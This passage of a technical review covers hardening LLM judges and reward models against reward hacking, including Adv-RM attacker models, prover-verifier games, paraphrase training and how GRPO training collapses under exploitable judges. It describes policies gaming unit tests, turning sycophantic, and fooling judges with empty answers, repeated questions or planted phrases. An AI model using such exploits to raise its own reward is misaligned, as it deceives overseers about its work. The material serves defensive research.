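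Removing the question from the prompt was simpler and worked better on mathematics. With only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's rate on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to zero. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. On NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs the question to decide whether two open-ended answers mean the same thing. The method would not work for a health judge without a reference answer, because the judge would have nothing to compare the response with.

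Zhao and colleagues tested their hardened judges only on fixed sets of responses and report no run in which a policy trained against one. This isn't enough to show, as they conclude, that the judges are safe to use in reinforcement learning, where the failure that prompted their work appeared.

### Teaching a judge what to ignore and what to notice

Empty answers are an easy case because they are always wrong. Length, bold type and a confident tone occur in both good and bad answers, so the judge has to learn to ignore them. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model trained on data in which the longer response is preferred 80% of the time. The model can be right 80% of the time just by counting words.

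Their remedy is to reuse responses to other questions. They take a question with its preferred and rejected responses, add the responses to two other randomly chosen questions, and form every possible pair of the six. Three rules give the labels:

- If both responses belong to the question, the original human preference stands.
- If only one belongs to the question, that one wins.
- If neither belongs, the pair is a tie.

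This adds 14 new pairs for each original one. A long response with bold type that won on its own question now loses on other questions, so its length and formatting no longer predict the label. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which features the reward model relies on.

The labels assume that a rejected response is still an acceptable answer to its own question. This assumption is risky for safety judgements. A health answer that recommends a fatal dose is on topic, so the second rule would prefer it to a harmless answer about something else. The developer should leave out unsafe answers when applying that rule, or label pairs that contain them by hand.

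Liu and colleagues tested the method on RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two responses. Average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but the change varied by category. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning, which means about 70% more errors there. Some of the difference between the models may come from the amount of training, since the hardened model trained on 2.4 million examples and the ordinary one on 700,000.

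They also ran a test that other developers could copy. They added a stock opening phrase to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data and retrained both reward models. Because they had planted the phrase themselves, they knew it had nothing to do with quality. They then gave each model a group of 8 or 64 responses to the same question, with the phrase added to some at random, and recorded which response it scored highest. The hardened model picked responses with the phrase less often than the other model did.

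#### Rewrites that should not change the verdict

Another way to teach a judge what to ignore is to reword an answer and require the same score. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) first measured how much rewording affects reward models by applying 28 changes to RewardBench, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. None of these should affect which response is better, but swapping the format of the final answers in mathematics problems reduced one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

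For training, they used only paraphrases, which Llama-3-70B wrote automatically. Their loss for each response is

(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²,

where R is the reward model's score, x the question, y the response, ỹ its paraphrase and s the human score. The first term penalises a wrong score, and the second penalises a difference between the two versions. They set α to 10. Suppose people gave a response 4, and the model gives 4 to the original and 3 to the paraphrase. The first term is 0 and the second is 10. If the developer simply added the paraphrase to the training data as another response worth 4, the same mistake would cost only 1.

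The table compares this model with one trained in the ordinary way.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training: original / altered text | Paraphrase training: original / altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

Altering the text now lowers accuracy less in every category. On chat questions, the average loss from changes other than paraphrasing fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. This is good evidence that a judge can learn to ignore changes it has not seen in training, at least when they keep the two responses in the same order.

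But accuracy on the original text fell in every category, and on safety the paraphrase-trained model was worse on both versions. Its safety accuracy dropped 5.8 points when the text changed, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary model, mainly because it was less accurate to begin with. A small drop does not by itself show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that gave every answer the same score would lose nothing. Wu and colleagues suggest that safety did not benefit because their training data contained no explicit safety examples. They also argue that the altered text is the better measure of quality, since reward models may have overfitted to the original benchmark. That may be true of RewardBench, but a developer can check whether it holds for a particular judge by testing it on new answers with human labels.

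#### Edits that should change the verdict

Training on rewrites with the same label can also make a judge less sensitive to differences that matter. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore add pairs in which one response is better. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and rewrites a response to be better or worse on one of them. The direction of the change determines the label. They combine these with tied pairs in which neither response belongs to the question, much like those of Liu and colleagues. They report that average accuracy on RewardBench improved by up to 5.4%.

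For the health judge, such a pair might be two versions of the same answer, one with a correct dose and one with a dangerous dose. If both have the same confident tone, the judge can only tell them apart by the dose. The rewriting model may make medical errors, so someone qualified has to check at least a sample of the pairs.

Both teams also discard many of the examples they generate. Liu and colleagues run their ordinary reward model on half of the new pairs and keep those where its predicted probability differs from the correct value by at least 0.2. Srivastava and colleagues keep the pairs that a baseline model gets wrong or is unsure about. This filtering partly restores the inner search, because it concentrates training on the judge's actual weaknesses. But it happens only once, before the new training starts, and can only select from examples the rules have produced.

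### Perturbing the human ratings instead of the text

The original min–max method works without these adjustments when it alters a set of numbers. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to human ratings, training a judge to predict how a group of annotators divides between the possible labels instead of only the most common label. Because each case has few annotators, the observed split may differ from the one a larger group would give.

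Suppose four of five physicians call an answer safe, so the observed split is (0.8, 0.2). The method looks for the nearby split that is worst for the judge. With the largest distance that Chen and colleagues tried, 0.25, the allowed range runs from about (0.62, 0.38) to (0.98, 0.02). If the judge predicts (0.9, 0.1), the worst case is (0.62, 0.38). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction is from a target distribution, rises from 0.04 for the observed split to 0.27 for the worst case. The method therefore penalizes the judge more heavily for being more confident than the physicians. The full loss also includes a smaller term for the most common label, which keeps training stable.

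Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the perturbations. On SummEval, a set of rated summaries, the perturbations reduced the divergence from 0.64 to 0.52 but left accuracy at 46.6%. On MNLI, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another, the divergence fell from 0.25 to 0.23 and accuracy stayed at 89.0%. Training with the perturbations made the predicted splits more realistic but did not make the most likely label correct more often.

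The evidence that adversarial training makes a judge more robust is weaker. Randomly altering the human ratings in the test set increased the divergence by almost the same amount with and without it (0.09 and 0.10 on SummEval). The experiments did not include manipulated answers, and nothing in the method prepares the judge for them. A developer might use the method to get more realistic probabilities, but it doesn't replace training on hostile text.

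### What to check after training

A fair test needs a second judge with the same base model, prompt and original training data, but without the hostile examples. The developer should run both judges on ordinary answers that people have labelled, and report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. The results should also be broken down by topic, since an improved average can hide a loss like the one on reasoning questions in RRM. Hardening adds nothing to the cost of each verdict, unlike a defence that calls a second model, but a hardened judge is less useful if it rejects more safe answers.

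Suppose training reduces the health judge's rate of wrong acceptance from 10% to 6% and raises its rate of wrong rejection from 5% to 8%. Over the 10,000 answers, the judge passes 20 fewer unsafe answers and rejects 285 more safe ones. The judge may have learned to recognise unsafe answers better, or it may only have become stricter. To find out, the developer can raise the score that the old judge requires to pass an answer until it also rejects 8% of the safe ones. If the old judge then also passes 6% of the unsafe answers, the developer could have had the same result without training. The comparison is worth repeating on hostile answers, where the result may differ.

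Small shifts towards rejection are hard to see if the developer tests the two judges on different answers. With 500 safe answers and a wrong-rejection rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 7%, so a rise of one point would go unnoticed. Testing both judges on the same answers detects smaller shifts, because only the changed verdicts matter. If the hardened judge newly rejects 15 of 1,000 safe answers and newly passes 5, the net rise is one point, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Some of the safe answers should have the same features as the hostile examples, such as a confident tone.

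The developer needs to know how the judge handles kinds of attack that were not in its training data. The test should leave out a whole kind at a time, because a judge trained on some examples of a kind has already seen attacks like the rest. If the training data covers confident tone, harmless padding, instructions to the judge and empty answers, the developer can train on three of these, test on the fourth, and repeat until each has been left out once. All versions of the same answer should stay on the same side of the split. The final judge can train on all four kinds, and the earlier results on the omitted kinds give a rough idea of how it will handle a new one.

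The developer should also look for new weaknesses in the hardened judge. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar to three of their empty responses and tried six of them on GPT-4o, which accepted one of them on half of the GSM8K questions. They do not report trying the new phrases on Master-RM. That test would not be enough anyway, because phrases similar to those that fooled an old judge are the ones a hardened judge is most likely to have learned to reject. The search has to start again from whatever the new judge still accepts.

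## Adversarial training with a model that searches for failures

A developer can find weaknesses that no rule covers by training a second model, the attacker, to write responses that the judge scores too highly. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, so nobody has to tell it what is wrong with the judge.

It is hard to label a high-scoring response as a mistake by the reward model, because the response may really be good. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues suggested searching for responses on which human annotators and a reward model disagree, but they never built such a system. Bukharin and colleagues think it would be expensive and difficult. Their own method, Adv-RM, which comes mainly from NVIDIA, uses a second reward model in place of the annotators.

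### How Adv-RM finds a failure and labels it

Call the reward model under attack R₁ and the second one R₂, with both sets of scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a response y to a question x, the attacker's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and

R₁(x, y) − C otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to responses to the same question from the attacker's starting model. C is a constant (25 in the experiments) that makes any response scoring below the threshold a bad result for the attacker. The weight λ is greater than 1 (Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12). With a weight of 1, the attacker could earn a reward for a response that both models score highly, as long as R₁ scores it higher.

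Take four invented responses to a question about combining two medicines, with λ = 10 and T(x) = 0.3.

| Attacker's response | R₁ | R₂ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident and dangerous | 1.4 | −2.0 | 1.4 + 20 = 21.4 |
| B: clear and correct | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 − 12 = −10.6 |
| C: garbled | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.1 − 25 = −24.9 |
| D: vague | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.9 + 12 = 12.9 |

Training makes the attacker write responses like A more often. The developer then keeps only the responses that R₁ scores above the threshold and whose weighted difference, R₁ − λR₂, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses (a z-score above 1.96). If ordinary responses have an average difference of 0 and a standard deviation of 9, the developer keeps A, which has a z-score of 2.4, and discards D, which has a z-score of 1.4.

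Each remaining response becomes the rejected half of a training pair. The preferred half is an ordinary response to the same question that R₁ scores above average, so nobody has to label the pair by hand. Suppose R₁ gives this ordinary response 0.6. The reward model's loss on the pair is

−log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

R₁ currently gives the intended order a probability of σ(0.6 − 1.4) = 31%, for a loss of 1.17. If retraining moves the two scores to 0.9 and −1.1, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

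Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human preferences and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, stopping after two rounds because their attack no longer worked.

### What the attack found and what retraining achieved

Bukharin and colleagues tested the attack on three large reward models with high scores on RewardBench. Four people and two language models then compared the responses without relying on the reward models' scores. The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the response that the reward model had scored lower.

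| Reward model under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

People read only about 50 pairs for each attack, so their figures for the two Nemotron models have standard errors of 5 to 6 points. The search still clearly did better than training a policy against the reward model for too long, which succeeded 18–24% of the time by the same human standard. On the 70B model, human judgements and Llama 405B's differed so much that a developer using Llama 405B as an automatic check would have thrown away most of the failures. The attacks may have fooled Llama 405B too, as Bukharin and colleagues suggest.

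Few people would have written a rule for these weaknesses. The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the question, the 70B model overrated long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the 340B model overrated text without punctuation. Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, so failures collected from one judge may be of little use for another.

For the retraining experiments, Bukharin and colleagues switched to smaller reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B. A policy trained against the adversarially trained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. In a synthetic test that used a larger reward model in place of human judgement, the policy's best quality was only slightly higher, so most of the benefit was that training ran longer before it went wrong.

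The hardened model scored 83.99 on RewardBench, against 83.29 for ordinary training. It gained on difficult chat questions (from 61.2 to 64.0) and reasoning (89.4 to 90.7), and lost a little on ordinary chat (97.2 to 96.1) and safety (85.4 to 85.1). Because the researchers also used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, these scores are weak evidence of an improvement, but they do make a large loss of ordinary accuracy unlikely.

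Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the responses the attacker found are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. This is plausible because thousands of responses may exploit only a few weaknesses. The same lack of variety limits what the developer can conclude from the stopping rule. When the attack fails after two rounds, the developer knows that this attacker can no longer find a failure, but a different attacker still might.

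The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Ordinary training uses 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy, and each round of Adv-RM adds 192 for the attacker and 32 for a new reward model. The threefold increase therefore applies to a developer who is going to train a policy anyway. For a judge that only screens answers, like the one in the health example, training time would rise from 32 GPU-hours to 480.

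### When disagreement gives the wrong label

Adv-RM treats a large disagreement between two models as a sign that the response is bad. With λ = 10, R₂'s score in practice determines the label. In the invented example, a response that R₁ scores at 1.4 passes the filter only if R₂ scores it below about −1.6.

If R₂ shares R₁'s mistake, both models score the bad response highly and the attacker gets no reward for finding it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious in their synthetic test because the two reward models learned from the same preferences and differed only in the order they saw them.

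*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared Adv-RM with its own method on failures of this kind. The method trains an attacker, the Hacker, against a frozen reward model. It also trains an Auditor, a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker gets more reward when it gets a high score and also deceives the Auditor. Later, when a policy is trained against the reward model, each reward is multiplied by the Auditor's probability raised to a power. With a power of 2, a probability of 0.9 leaves 81% of the reward and a probability of 0.2 leaves 4%.

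The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. A sycophantic answer is one that abandons a correct claim because the user disagrees, and gaming means writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Code that games its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
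| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM removed a good part of the problem, and Beigi and colleagues attribute the substantial remainder to biases that both reward models had learned from the same data. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but the explanation fits the failures. If annotators tended to prefer agreeable answers, two models trained on their choices will probably both reward agreement.

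R₂ can also give a low score to a response that R₁ is right to score highly. Suppose R₂ has learned to prefer long, cautious answers, and the attacker writes a two-line reply telling the user to call an ambulance immediately. Even if that advice is correct, Adv-RM labels the reply as the worse response, and retraining teaches R₁ to make R₂'s mistake. The risk would be greater without the filter, because Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement was almost useless for predicting the quality of ordinary responses.

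Beigi and colleagues also warn against labelling every high-scoring response from an attacker as bad. Their filter selects responses that score higher than the one people preferred but differ from the one they rejected in an unusual direction inside the reward model. Without the filter, the Auditor's average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the share of gamed code after training rose from 18.4% to 27.9%. Confirming each failure with task measurements instead gave an AUROC of 0.80, about the same as the filter. This is encouraging for sycophancy, length and gamed tests, which researchers can measure, but nobody has a comparable measurement for the safety of health advice.

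#### Labels that people have to check

The developer of the health judge should have physicians read a random sample of the found pairs, without telling them which response came from the attacker. In the attacks on the two Nemotron models, people did not confirm 17% and 21% of the supposed failures. Some of those responses may have been equally good rather than better, but a training label that ranks one above the other is still wrong. If physicians confirm 80 of 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 71–87%, so about 130 to 290 of 1,000 labels would be doubtful. Checking all 1,000 pairs at five minutes each would take about 83 hours, which is realistic since using more pairs didn't help.

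The preferred responses also need checking, because R₁, which has known weaknesses, chose them. If 5% of the assistant's ordinary answers are unsafe and R₁ doesn't detect them, about 50 of the 1,000 preferred responses will be unsafe. The ranking within such a pair may still be right, since the attacker's response may be worse, but the developer can't reuse its preferred response as an example of an answer the judge should pass.

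Physicians should also read some of the attacker's responses that both reward models scored highly, because the filter discards these responses and they will include any failures that the two models share.

### Games in which the task supplies the label

Labelling is much easier when a program can check the answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), an early experiment at OpenAI, used school mathematics problems with known answers. One model, the prover, plays two roles. The helpful prover has to write correct solutions that convince a smaller model, the verifier, and the sneaky prover has to write incorrect solutions that are just as convincing. A program compares each final answer with the known one, so a wrong solution is labelled wrong even if every judge accepts it, and the sneaky prover earns no credit for a correct solution.

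Each round begins by training a new verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model and the provers of earlier rounds. Kirchner and colleagues then tested the verifiers against new attackers, each trained with one of three kinds of reward. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attacker after the initial round found an exploit within 8,000 training steps. When it was a thousandth of the size, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, although the researchers could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

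They also gave contractors 45 seconds to check each solution. Over the rounds, the contractors became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The second result comes from a pilot with design flaws, but it matters if people are to confirm the failures that an attacker finds. An attacker trained against a better judge may write mistakes that hurried reviewers miss.

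One version of the game worked poorly. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the two roles had developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Adv-RM's pairs could cause a similar problem. If most of the rejected responses lack punctuation, the reward model can learn to reward punctuation without getting any better at detecting a dangerous dose.

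*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) later applied the idea to single steps of a solution. It trains a generator to alter a correct step so that it becomes wrong but the judge still accepts it. The generator's reward is 1 if the judge accepts the wrong step, 0 if the judge catches the error and −1 if the step is still correct. Half of the judge's training data consists of correct steps, and the other half comes from current and past versions of the generator, so that the judge continues to catch old errors.

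A program labels each altered step by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with a reference solution. It could mark a valid alternative step as wrong. Juneja and colleagues report that using their judge to guide a model through problems raises accuracy by an average of 3.4 points over the best competing judge. A simple average of the scores in their main table gives a gain of about 2.3 points, and their judge did better with all four models they tested.

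The judge can also learn alongside the policy, without a separate attacker. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates both after every batch of mathematics problems. The correct example in each training pair is a solution by the policy that a rule-based checker has accepted. In a preliminary test of this strict checker, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct, but it rejected 204 of the 549 correct ones. For the incorrect example, a language model rewrites the correct solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker must reject the result. Because the checker rejects many correct answers, this second check is weaker than the first. The policy's average accuracy rose by only 0.54% with one small model, but the main aim was to prevent the policy from exploiting a fixed judge.

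### Joint training without an answer key

Open-ended tasks need another source of labels. *RLAC* (2025) narrows what has to be checked: a critic names one requirement that a response probably fails, an outside validator checks that requirement, and the verdict is used to train both the critic and the model that wrote the response. A physician could act as the validator, since checking whether an answer omits a particular drug interaction is quicker than grading the whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) adapts the method to questions about social situations in video clips and adds a check that each criticised claim occurs in the response. Without this check, the critic could earn rewards for attacking claims that the response never made.

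Labels can also come from experts' work. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer and must identify the expert's or declare a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) points out that in such methods the critic entirely replaces checking whether answers are correct. The label records who wrote an answer, which is a poor substitute for correctness once the policy sometimes matches the expert.

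A judge trained together with the policy still needs outside labels. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) uses one model for both jobs and finds that the model can still raise its own rewards by grading more leniently. The method therefore mixes in examples with known labels and penalises the model for approving items that should fail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that outside human preference data remains necessary. It warns that a judge and a policy that adapt only to each other may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

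*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested in clinical counselling whether training on many discovered failures can permanently repair a reward model. The researchers collected replies in which a policy had exploited a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. One language model had described each exploit, and a second had marked the replies that contained it. The researchers paired these replies with high-scoring ones that contained no known exploit, added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, and retrained the reward model.

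Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the ordinary test set, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When Baldo and colleagues trained a new policy against the retrained model, the reward rose throughout, but quality on a separate counselling benchmark first improved and then declined, as it had with the original model. The new policy's exploits mostly differed from the old ones. They had better results when they left the reward model unchanged and updated a list of penalties while the policy trained. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent replies and could add one penalty for a habit that seemed to raise the reward. Late in training, the policy averaged 3.84 on the benchmark with these penalties and 3.39 without them.

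## Checking a hardened judge while another model is trained against it

A judge can do well on a fixed test and still fail as a training signal, because training changes the outputs it has to grade. For example, the health judge passes unsafe answers written in an assured tone. If training spreads that tone from 50 to 400 of every 500 unsafe answers, the judge wrongly accepts 80% of them instead of 10%, although the judge itself has not changed.

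*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports a similar case. A small model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers did well on static tests before a policy was trained against it. At each checkpoint during that training, GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions. After about 450 steps, the small model's rewards diverged sharply from GPT-4o's verdicts, and training eventually collapsed. Neither a rule-based checker nor an untrained verifier caused this instability.

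### How J affects the speed of learning

Suppose the policy earns 1 when the judge passes an answer and 0 when the judge rejects it. If *a* is the rate of wrong acceptance and *r* the rate of wrong rejection, a safe answer earns 1 − *r* on average and an unsafe one earns *a*. The difference is

J = 1 − a − r.

This is Youden's J again, and for the health judge it is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how J affects Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If a share *u* of the answers is unsafe, the average reward is (1 − r) − Ju. After the subtraction, a safe answer gets Ju on average and an unsafe one gets −J(1 − u). With 5% unsafe answers, the health judge gives +0.0425 to safe answers and −0.8075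 to unsafe ones. A perfect judge would give +0.05 and −0.95, so the health judge's signal has the right direction and 85% of the full strength.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In Rad and colleagues' simplest model, the share of unsafe answers changes at the rate

du/dt = −η (J / σ) u²(1 − u)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J is positive, unsafe answers become rarer. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, unsafe answers take over. Because σ also depends on the judge's errors (0.29 for the health judge at this point, 0.22 for a perfect one), learning starts at about 64% of full speed, not 85%. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb that a J of 0.5 doubles the number of steps leaves this factor out.

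They tested the prediction on Python problems, using unit test results as the correct verdicts and flipping some of them at random. Qwen2.5-3B solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows the average over five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | Wrong acceptance | Wrong rejection | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
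| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The sign of J predicted the direction in every case. The paper's stronger claim is that noisy training eventually reaches the same result as clean training. These runs don't show this, because they stopped while the noisy ones were still behind.

Rad and colleagues also conclude that wrong acceptances are especially dangerous, because they do more harm than wrong rejections at the same J of 0.3. For random errors, their own formula suggests that this depends on how often the model already succeeds. If the model solved 12.8% of attempts on every problem, σ would be 0.44 with only wrong acceptances and 0.19 with only wrong rejections, so learning would start more than twice as fast with only wrong rejections. For an assistant 95% of whose answers are already safe, σ would be 0.12 with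 only wrong acceptances and 0.45 with only wrong rejections, so random wrong rejections would slow learning more.

J does not fully predict the outcome of training, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark after the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only a delay. Gupta and Joshi also note that random errors can lower the final accuracy if the developer has a fixed budget or penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point.

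### Why exploitable errors can end it

The derivation assumes that every unsafe answer has the same chance of passing, but in the example with the assured tone, an unsafe answer always earns 1 if it has the tone and 0 if it doesn't. A safe answer earns 0.95 on average, because the judge sometimes rejects it. Training therefore slightly favours unsafe answers in that tone over safe ones, even though J starts at 0.85. J falls to 0.15 when 400 of every 500 unsafe answers have the tone, and to −0.05 when all of them do, so a developer who measured J only at the start would miss the decline.

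Egashira and colleagues compared the possible outcomes in a setting where they knew every correct verdict. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers over 500 steps. An exact checker supplied the rewards, and they introduced one kind of error into it at a time.

| Planted error | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Delay |
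| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing the name of a programming language | Collapse |

In a delay, the policy learns more slowly but finishes close to the result of clean training. Gupta and Joshi report an exception in OLMo, which finished lower when the checker rejected half of its correct answers at random. In a plateau, the policy improves and then stalls because nearly every answer already earns the full reward. In a collapse, the policy loses ability it had. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a clean checker, 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the programming language.

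The two words led to such different results because the policy wrote the polite word before ordinary, mostly correct working, but accompanied the programming language with imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is the average true advantage of the outputs that contain it, in standard deviations from the group's mean. If 60% of all answers are correct, a trigger whose outputs are correct 80% of the time has a conditional advantage of +0.41, and one whose outputs are correct 20% of the time has −0.82. Common triggers tended to cause collapse if their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value usually died out.

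The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse policy. Systematically rejecting correct answers did less harm. Even when the checker rejected every answer in English, an extreme test, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

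Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker every 10 steps made a plateau more like a delay, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working. To do the same for the health judge, physicians would have to supply half of all rewards, which is hardly practical.

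### The same pattern with LLM judges

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an LLM judge. The policy received the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its output had a certain feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings the policy learned to exploit the bonus, after between 68 and 478 steps. It did so sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good answers. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

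This can happen even without a planted bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and again with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge decided which items on a list of criteria an answer met. On a fixed set of answers, 10.3% of the weak judge's verdicts and 4.8% of the strong judge's were wrong acceptances, measured against a panel of three frontier models from different companies.

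Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which an answer had gained credit since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. The share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

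A stronger judge does not correct a poor list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that after a model was trained with the strong judge, judges that assessed the answers without the list still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

### Hardened judges in reinforcement learning

Most evidence that hardening works comes from fixed tests, as with Master-RM. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), Li, Wu and Liu also trained policies against a hardened judge. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results, 5 of 10 runs on a set of maths problems collapsed with the original judge, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on short texts that a search had found to fool it. Over ten runs, the average number of wrong acceptances during training fell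 from 655 to 42, and hardening prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets.

The average overstates the improvement in a typical run because a few very bad runs had pushed it up. The median still fell by about three quarters, from 168 to 40. The result also comes from a single pairing of policy and judge.

A fresh search against the hardened judges found new texts that they wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. These rates are compatible with the good results in training, because a search that targets the judge directly can find texts that the policy would rarely produce. The judge had learned to resist the texts that the policy produced in those runs, but a different policy or a longer run might find others that it wrongly accepts.

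Only seven of the 58 studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis tested a defence against exploitable wrong acceptances during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The seven don't include Adv-RM, because the synthesis mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, but adding it would still leave little evidence. A developer who hardens a judge for a new task therefore can't be sure the defence will work, and needs to keep checking the judge during training.

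### Reasoning judges and a misled evaluator

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before giving a score. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b in place of human judgement to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores, some with reasoning and some without. They then trained three policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

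The table shows each judge's agreement with the evaluator on a fixed test, alongside the outcome of training. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement and, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Evaluator's view of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 0.878 | Poor by the end |
| No reasoning, 14B, with the evaluator's criteria for each question | 0.897 | Poor by the end |
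| Reasoning, 8B, without examples of the evaluator's reasoning | 0.860 | Poor by the end |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained on the evaluator's reasoning | 0.859 | Very good |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained on the evaluator's reasoning | 0.893 | Very good |

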